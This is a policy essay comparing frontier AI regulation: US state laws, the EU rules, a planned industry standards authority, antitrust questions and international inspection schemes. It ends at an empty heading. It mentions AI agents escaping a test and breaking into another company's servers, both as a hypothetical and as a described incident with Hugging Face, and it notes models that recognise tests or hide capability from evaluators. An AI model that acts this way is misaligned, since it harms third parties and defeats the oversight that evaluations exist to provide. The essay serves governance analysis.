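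Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's law with California's and New York's as rules under which developers generally assess and disclose their risks, and presents outside verification as what is new in Illinois. This understates the European system, because an evaluator under the Code tests the model itself, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its procedures.

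Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer that stood to gain $100 million by skipping tests would be deterred if it had more than a 1 in 6 chance of receiving that fine.

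### The rules side by side

| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Access | Highest penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | The developer, on topics the law lists | State offices, from reports | What the developer or a whistleblower discloses | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York (from January 2027) | The developer; the state can add rules | A new state office, from reports | What the developer discloses | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Only if the developer has not registered |
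| Illinois (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | The developer, on topics the law lists | An auditor the developer hires | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Only if the developer has not registered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, above a federal minimum | An auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
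| Federal voluntary testing | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | CAISI | What the developer offers | None | None |
| European Union (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer, within the Act and Code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission | Documents and the model, on the Commission's demand | 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million if higher | Yes |

In every row except voluntary testing, the developer writes most of its own standard. The regimes differ much more in who checks the developer against that standard and what happens if the developer fails the check.

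### One developer under all the rules

Suppose a Californian company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a new model in early 2028. It uses the model internally for three months and then releases it in the United States and Europe. In the second month of internal use, a group of its agents escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt.

Much of the paperwork overlaps, so the company can reuse it. One carefully written framework could meet the requirements of all three states and most of those in the European Code. Each state accepts a system card as the report on a new model. The company sends its quarterly summaries of internal risks to three state offices, which is tedious but inexpensive for a company of this size.

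The break-in is harder to deal with because it may not meet the definition of a critical safety incident that New York, Illinois and California share. If it does, the company has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California, but its lawyers could reasonably advise that it need not tell any of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would clearly have to report the break-in within 72 hours. In Europe, the Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is uncertain whether this duty applies because the company has not yet put the model on the European market.

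An auditor for Illinois then reviews whether the company followed its framework, and an evaluator for Europe tests the model. If the FRONTIER Act were law and its deadlines had arrived, a federal auditor would replace the one for Illinois, and a licensed verifier would judge the safeguards. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, but none of the American laws gives credit for a European evaluation. The company might hire one organisation to do several of these jobs. That would save money and require fewer scarce experts, but any blind spot the organisation had would affect every check it carried out.

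The requirements rarely contradict one another, and a company that follows the strictest rule on each point will usually satisfy the rest. The most likely conflict is over secrecy, because the Commission can demand access to a model that American officials might consider too sensitive to share with foreigners. A more immediate difficulty is that the company has to prepare for an Illinois audit that Congress or a court may cancel.

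No outsider has to approve a model's release. The European evaluator may have raised concerns, but the company decides whether to release the model anyway. If it does, the Commission can then order the model off the European market. The three state laws give no American official this power.

A start-up could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on a model as large as this company's, and sell nothing. It would not be a large developer in California, New York or Illinois, because it would have no revenue. It would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's upper two tiers for the same reason. If it used the model only to speed up its own research, it might not come under the European rules either. It would have to report a critical safety incident to the American authorities, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier.

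## An industry standards body: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry can also write common rules without waiting for a legislature. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, whereas the three companies now plan to start without any government oversight.

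### How stockbrokers regulate themselves

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, sets exams for the people who sell shares and bonds, inspects firms' books and searches trading records for signs of fraud. The firms pay for this through fees, some of which rise with their revenue. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business, because federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to be a member.

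The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and can penalise FINRA itself.

A 1938 law let brokers form associations under SEC supervision, and they set one up the next year. Membership was formally voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983, but members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, which was a strong reason to join. AI developers have no similar discounts to withhold, though large customers or insurers could insist on membership, as the nuclear operators' insurer does with INPO.

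FINRA has also missed serious wrongdoing. Both FINRA and the SEC had examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, a FINRA member, but neither uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority. An AI standards body that examined only released models could similarly miss problems in a company's internal systems.

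The courts have made FINRA more dependent on the SEC. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court was concerned that a private organisation would be using government power without a government official in charge. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep models off the market, it would probably need to put a federal agency above that body for the same reason.

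### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would develop tests for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on those that affect national security.

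Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This requirement would cover American and foreign developers, and both open and closed models. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later build its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

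Thirty days would be a third to a half of the time between Anthropic's recent releases, so the review could slow a company down noticeably. But "up to" thirty days is only a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before launch would still comply. The review would also come too late for an accident during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, whereas the American laws use computing power and revenue. His definition would cover a start-up with a very capable model and no sales, if it wanted to release the model. Models that scored below the threshold would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

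Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, and that the US government had intervened twice in the previous five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. A company that expects more such interventions has a commercial reason to prefer a review with a known length and published tests.

### How the government dropped out

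The White House was interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Representatives of the three companies began meeting regularly that month, and officials drafted an executive order.

The order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the White House had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer, according to a Cailian Press report (2026). Wallstreetcn's summary of The Information's reporting (2026) attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then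 told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got more involved.

OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

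Zuckerberg and Huang did later sign the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, so they may object less to outside checks than to a body in which their competitors have a say. The accord might still lead to some central oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but a committee of that size could hardly test models itself.

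### What the Authority would do

Wallstreetcn lists four planned functions. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation could be useful soon, because large developers will need auditors in Illinois from January 2028.

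The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government, but some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted to add to its tests. It is unclear which result would count if the two bodies tested the same model and reached different conclusions.

Membership was also undecided. Meta, one of the largest American developers, was not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and neither were many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

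The candidates for the Authority's senior posts show how hard it will be to find people without ties to the industry or its evaluators. The group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. METR might want accreditation from the Authority, and OpenAI would have to follow the Authority's standards. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

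As of early December 2026, the Authority did not appear to have opened, though the companies' target date had not yet passed. The table compares the September plan with FINRA and Hassabis's proposal.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided, and no law would require it |
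| Funding | Fees from member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced; presumably the founding companies |
| Access | Members must open their books and answer questions | Models, up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | None announced |
| Board | More public members than industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
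| Government supervision | The SEC | A federal role | None |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. Expulsion would be a weak threat, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models. In the two-developer game, better checking would raise q, the chance of detection, but F, the fine, would stay close to zero.

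The founders could bind themselves by contract, for instance by each depositing a large sum that it would forfeit if it broke a rule. State law might also penalize violations. A company that wrote the Authority's standards into its published safety framework would make them enforceable in California, but fear of a fine might persuade the company to leave them out.

### Money, secrets and measurement

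Nguyen and Tabassi were chief AI officers or advisers at two federal agencies, and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. They responded to Hassabis's proposal before the government dropped out. They did not object to copying FINRA, but they raised five design questions, about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Independence is a problem whenever companies pay the body that judges them, as it was with credit-rating agencies before 2008. FINRA protects its independence mainly through a majority of public members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which those members acquire conflicts of interest. They would instead divide the work. The people who define what counts as safe would receive no industry money, companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and institutions with a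 public purpose would evaluate the models. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

This would leave the companies much less control than they would have over an Authority they had founded and funded. But the money has to come from a neutral source. Congress could provide it, though it has not passed a frontier AI law. Charities that fund AI safety research could too, but they might attract the same complaints critics have made about METR's connections. The sum need not be large, since writing standards requires far less computing power than testing models.

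Testing frontier AI raises a national security problem that has no real equivalent at FINRA. An evaluator might find that a model can break into a widely used system, and that finding would be valuable to an attacker. A body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to pass on intelligence about threats without writing the tests. They also want rules from the first day about which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. A purely private Authority could protect trade secrets by contract, but it would need the government's help to handle classified findings.

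Nguyen and colleagues propose multiyear contracts that commit a company to providing both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. A developer could then no longer punish an unwelcome report by quietly withdrawing either. The founders could adopt this without any new law, so whether they do will be a good early test of how independent they want the Authority to be. Finding testers is harder because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, so that they aren't just waiting for a job at a developer.

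Measurement may be the hardest problem. Models change after they are assessed, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes, monitoring continuously, and admitting that early results are provisional. However, process certificates did little to improve Responsible Care. The Authority would probably have to check how a company manages risk and also test its safeguards by attacking them.

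Their remaining concern is legitimacy. Foreign governments may be reluctant to accept an American body that industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy and studies only what companies and security agencies fear. The proposed remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start.

### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that he does not oppose guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them".

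Under Hassabis's version, companies below the frontier would face no requirements, and any company could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. That answers part of the charge, but whoever chooses the benchmarks still decides where the frontier begins. Three market leaders could set the threshold just low enough to include a rival who was catching up, then require tests that favored their own products. They could also set it too high and exempt a dangerous model.

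Another objection is that audits would burden small companies more than large ones. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks called the audits in Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If the Authority cost $100 million a year and ten members shared that equally, each would pay $10 million. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 10 percent for one with revenue of $100 million. Fees in proportion to revenue would remove most of the difference, but a small company would still have to spend staff time on assessments.

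Custom models raise a problem that an exemption for small companies does not solve. Suppose a hospital downloads a frontier-class open model and trains it further on medical records. The result would probably still score above the threshold, so the hospital would need a review. If the Authority exempted all modified copies, someone could strip out a model's safeguards and release it under the exemption. A narrower rule might exempt modified copies kept for private use, but require a review if the owner publishes the copy or it has gained dangerous abilities.

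Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry than small companies in general. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models as services, so they can repair a filter or cut off a user after release, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights. A standard that required these powers would exclude every open-weight model, however harmless. Such a standard could be defended for a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, because nobody can recall published weights, but it would be hard to defend as a general rule. Developers of open models would want votes on the board before anyone wrote it.

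The argument for going ahead anyway is that the companies have the expertise and nobody else is acting. In December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement". A private body could agree on a format for incident reports within months, and a later law could adopt it. Brokers, for example, ran a nominally voluntary association for more than forty years before Congress made membership mandatory.

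However, they did so under the SEC's supervision. The Authority's founders also seem to know that a voluntary body cannot bind companies that stay out, since Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to develop safety standards, and three of the four now want another body. A person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. Either the forum did not do enough or the companies now want a body with more authority, and they have not yet explained where that authority would come from.

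### A common test or a common delay

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors only if they restrain trade unreasonably. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give every new model the same virology test and publish the score, each could still release its model whenever it liked and at any price, and customers would learn something useful. Courts usually weigh the benefits of this kind of standard against any harm to competition, and a fair standard has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

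Now suppose the companies agree that none of them will release a new model before March. Customers have to wait whatever the tests show, and no company has to fear that a rival will launch first. When competitors agree to limit what they sell, courts often condemn the agreement without examining the reasons for it in detail.

A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. The society's reasoning closely resembled the race-to-the-bottom argument. Under the Court's reasoning, companies that want relief from competition for the sake of safety have to ask Congress for it.

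An agreement not to release any model that fails the test works like a quality standard, but it also keeps products off the market. It would be easier to defend in court if the criteria were public and fixed in advance, if people outside the companies judged the results, and if a developer who disagreed could still release the model and lose its certificate. However, that last condition would weaken the agreement as a protection against dangerous models.

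Two older cases show why antitrust authorities are wary of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would have reduced it. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court later held that the company leading the effort was not immune from an antitrust suit. Developers of open-weight models fear that an industry standards body could shut out their products in a similar way.

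Writing about standards in general, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp has argued that courts lack the expertise to judge whether a technical standard is good, and that they should usually reject antitrust challenges to standards the government is heavily involved in setting. Gomez's complaint supports letting courts hear such challenges, because an outsider who cannot sue has little protection against a standard its competitors wrote. Both positions give the companies a reason to want a federal supervisor. Courts have exempted some of the brokers' collective rules from antitrust law because the SEC oversees them, but the Authority would have no such protection.

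The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it intends to challenge their plans, but the letter would not stop a competitor from suing. They would be wise to start with common tests and incident reports, where the legal risk is low. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentioned would need a law, or at least an agency with clear authority to order it.

### Several licensed regulators

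Instead of relying on a single body run by the market leaders, a government could license several private regulators, each with its own standards and methods, and let developers choose among them. In a voluntary version, a developer that met its regulator's standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users do with its models. The regulators would compete on cost and the quality of their technical work. They would also try different tests, so a mistake in one standard would not affect every developer.

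Developers could pick the most lenient regulator, as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules. The government would therefore have to review each regulator regularly and revoke its licence if it ignored violations. If a regulator lost its licence, the developers it had certified would lose their legal protection until another regulator accepted them. A reckless or deceitful developer would get no protection even if certified.

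Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the legal protection would cost it $300 million. The developer does better with a strict regulator if the chance of the government revoking the lenient one's licence is more than 1 in 30 each year. The chance may be much lower if officials rarely check on regulators, or if there are only two regulators and the government needs both.

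The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are similar to this scheme, but compulsory. They would judge the developer's own framework, whereas licensed regulators would also write the standard. Using licensed regulators would mean that companies no longer write the rules, without requiring the government to have all the expertise itself.

The voluntary version offers protection from lawsuits over misuse, which is valuable to a company whose customers might build weapons or hack banks. It would give little reason to join to a developer that worried mainly about accidents, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer telling them to. For frontier AI, this may be the worst place to have a gap. Several regulators would also need several teams of experts, and there are already too few experts to staff one.

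## Proposals for common international rules on frontier AI

An American standards body could not bind a developer in China, and European regulators would not have to accept its certificates. In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies proposed several international plans. None yet binds developers, but together they contain most of the parts a binding system would need.

### What exists so far

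*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short September statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for "mandatory" testing before release, although only governments can make testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories, and 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not, though Britain's prime minister hopes to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

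Britain, France and Japan signed a more detailed text in November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The developers promise to keep a way of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could sign without changing anything.

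The declaration also gives a role to the network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Its members test the same model and compare results. The first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and later ones covered several languages and AI agents. Anyone can download Llama, so the first exercise did not show whether the institutes could get a company's unreleased model.

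The G7's voluntary reporting framework grew out of its 2023 Hiroshima process. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers without verifying them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025.

OpenAI wants the United States to lead the development of global AI standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible. The standards would also cover AI that helps to build better AI. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the plan would build on CAISI, the US government's testing body, and asks whether China would trust the United States to define global standards.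 According to Stan, Sam Altman repeated the call for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September.

In separate talks, the United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A regular dialogue was to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

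The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most definite result was an agreement, as described by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

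| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have promised | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing specific | Whether signatories later pass laws |
| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | A common evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; shared findings | Whether test findings appear in a common format |
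| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Technical cooperation | Published results of joint tests |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire | Whether the answers match a company's other documents |
| OpenAI's plan | One company so far | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| US–China talks | The two governments | An alert channel; human involvement in major military action | Almost nothing |

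The two countries that matter most for a race have made the promises that are hardest to check. Common rules could still develop if companies and governments outside one large market adopted its rules, if willing countries accepted one another's tests, or if states signed a treaty that provides for inspectors.

### Whether European rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules to the rest of the world. This spread resembles the "California effect" that Vogel described for car exhaust rules. Bradford adds that companies follow the European rule everywhere only if running two versions of a product would cost more than running one.

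This condition divides frontier safety measures into two groups. A company trains a model once for the whole world, so if European law makes it test whether the model helps with biological weapons or guard the weights better, people in India benefit too. Filters, however, are easy to vary by country, so a developer could block certain requests from users in Europe and allow them elsewhere.

Companies have reacted to European data protection law in opposite ways. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them out of the law's reach.

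The best evidence that the EU's AI rules are spreading is that most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter of its Code of Practice. South Korea has also passed an AI law that, like the EU's, sorts systems by risk and places safety duties on developers of the largest models. But its highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), too little to matter to a frontier developer, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties.

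Companies can also keep their products out of Europe. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had already withheld some of its models there in 2024 because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Safety frameworks, the central idea in the Code, began with American companies, so in this case much of the influence ran from those companies to Brussels. The American government has also pushed back, with President Trump threatening tariffs in August 2025 on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

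The European rules help limit a race to the bottom because they base fines on worldwide revenue, which can deter carelessness by a Californian developer that sells in Europe. They do nothing about a Chinese developer that serves only its home market, or an American one that keeps its best model for its own research, and a government worried about losing a race would watch those developers most closely.

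### Common tests among willing countries

Under mutual recognition, Britain's institute might test a new model and send its results to Canada and Japan, which would accept them without repeating the work. This would help because there are so few specialists. If, for example, a proper evaluation takes six specialists and checking someone else's takes two, nine countries working separately would need 54 specialists, while nine that shared one evaluation would need 22.

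Countries could accept each other's test results and still make their own regulatory decisions. Canada might accept a British finding that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, but set its own conditions for selling the model in Canada. It would keep the power to act on its own, which foreign regulators used to ground the 737 MAX, and would not automatically be bound by an overly lenient British decision.

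Mutual recognition requires the institutes to be about equally good at finding problems, and joint tests could show whether they are. The network could give every member a model with a hidden fault and see who found it, as whoever pays the auditors might do in an AI version of the Gujarat trial. If an institute missed the fault, other members would not recognise its country's certificates until it improved. So far the joint exercises have compared methods, and no member's standing has depended on the outcome.

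The Paris Declaration proposes publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository and adopting common classifications of incidents. These steps are modest, but a country can take them without waiting for the United States or China, and more ambitious measures would require them.

The coalition's weakness is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British or Japanese institute can get access to their unreleased models only if the developer, and perhaps its government, agrees. The willing countries could make this access a condition of selling in their markets. This would work if Britain, France, Germany and Japan acted together, but probably not if one of them acted alone against a determined company.

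### A treaty with inspectors

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes borrowing from the nuclear system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits most states to accept those inspections.

An International AI Agency would play the first role. Each country would regulate its own developers, requiring risk assessments and possibly approval before the largest training runs. The agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join. Belfield proposes building it in stages, starting with joint evaluations by the network of institutes and ending with trial inspections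 of data centres.

A Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries without a certified regulatory system by barring them from importing the most advanced AI chips. Exporting countries would first give each of these chips an identity number and record it in a registry, then track its owners and audit a random sample of chips, and later add controls to the chips themselves. Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

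The United States already restricts chip exports, and in November it tightened the rules on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These controls depend mainly on which chip is sold and who buys it. Under Belfield's plan, a country could earn access to chips by regulating its developers well, so the controls would reward compliance as well as keep chips from a rival.

That reward may be shrinking. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". Once China can make enough good chips, threatening to cut off imports will have little effect. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power in one place, and Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if they did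 not.

### What inspectors could see

A very large training run is hard to hide. If each of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in American law, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts. Electricity records would reveal a site of that size, and infrared images could reveal an undeclared one. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, about 3,200 chips could do the same job two years later.

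*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of using hardware to monitor AI and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. AI training cannot be distinguished from a climate simulation by its power use. Software that examines a data centre's activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise the activity.

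Software that detects undeclared training runs with 95 percent accuracy may still not be accurate enough. Suppose it catches 95 percent of undeclared runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of other work. If inspectors use it to review 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of them undeclared training runs, they can expect about 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, and each false one might start a diplomatic dispute.

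Inspectors would do better with chips they knew about. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a run nobody declared. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing. If an operator were secretly using 5 percent of the chips it had declared idle, puzzles sent to 60 of them would reach at least one busy chip with probability

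1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

Checking the chips listed in a registry does not reveal chips missing from it. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where they regularly visited declared sites before 1991 without discovering the secret weapons programme. States later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. One design would take up less than 1 percent of the space on an H100. But no working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require the meters. Ansari thinks the meters need only reveal tampering, as the IAEA's equipment does, because no chip can resist every attack by a state.

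| What inspectors want to know | Evidence they could use | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large computing sites are | Chip registry, power records, infrared images | Smaller sites and unregistered chips |
| Whether a known site ran an undeclared training run | Cloud records, activity software, puzzles sent to chips | Training disguised as other work or split between sites |
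| How much computing a run used | The operator's records; chip meters, once they exist | False records |
| What a model can do | Tests with access to the model | A stronger version held back; a model that recognises the test |
| Whether safeguards are in use | Attacks on the public product, evaluators on site | Changes after the visit |
| Where downloadable weights have gone | Download records from hosting sites | Every later copy |

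Counting training operations also misses part of what makes a model dangerous. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can become more capable after training if it has more time to reason, makes repeated attempts or uses tools. A capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design may need only 10^24 in another that uses more computation when it answers. Of twenty ways to govern models in use, fifteen rely on technology that companies already run, but none is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself. The most thorough audits might do better, though Brundage and colleagues judged in January that the two highest levels of assurance were not yet feasible.

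Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to regulate. Inspectors can test such a model before its developer publishes it, but afterwards anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards and run it on private machines. A cloud company could still monitor customers who rent its computers, but not people who use their own. A treaty would therefore have to apply its strictest check just before publication. The Paris Declaration acknowledges both the risk of people removing safeguards and the value of open models for research, but doesn't say how to weigh them.

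### Letting rivals test each other

Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults and no reason to hide them, unlike an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The companies also already have the necessary skills, so governments would not need to train inspectors first.

A rival that reports a developer's faults has a reason to invent or exaggerate them, and fines deter carelessness less when careful developers may also have to pay them. Test results also easily become part of the competition between countries. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and easier to hijack than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof of American dominance. The findings may well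 have been correct, but Chinese officials had little reason to treat them as neutral.

Security is a bigger problem. A tester that found a way around a model's safeguards, or learned that the model could break into a common operating system, would have information useful to an intelligence service, and Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The tester could also train its own model on the answers it collected. The company being tested would also choose which model to hand over.

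The two sides could reduce these risks by exchanging tests instead of models. Chinese experts would write questions, and an American team would run them in front of observers, who would see only the scores. The observers would still need a way to confirm that the team had tested the right model. It would be safer to start with models that anyone can download. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already tested other companies' models, and experts from both countries could run the same tests on the same open models and compare their results.

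### Objections to common rules

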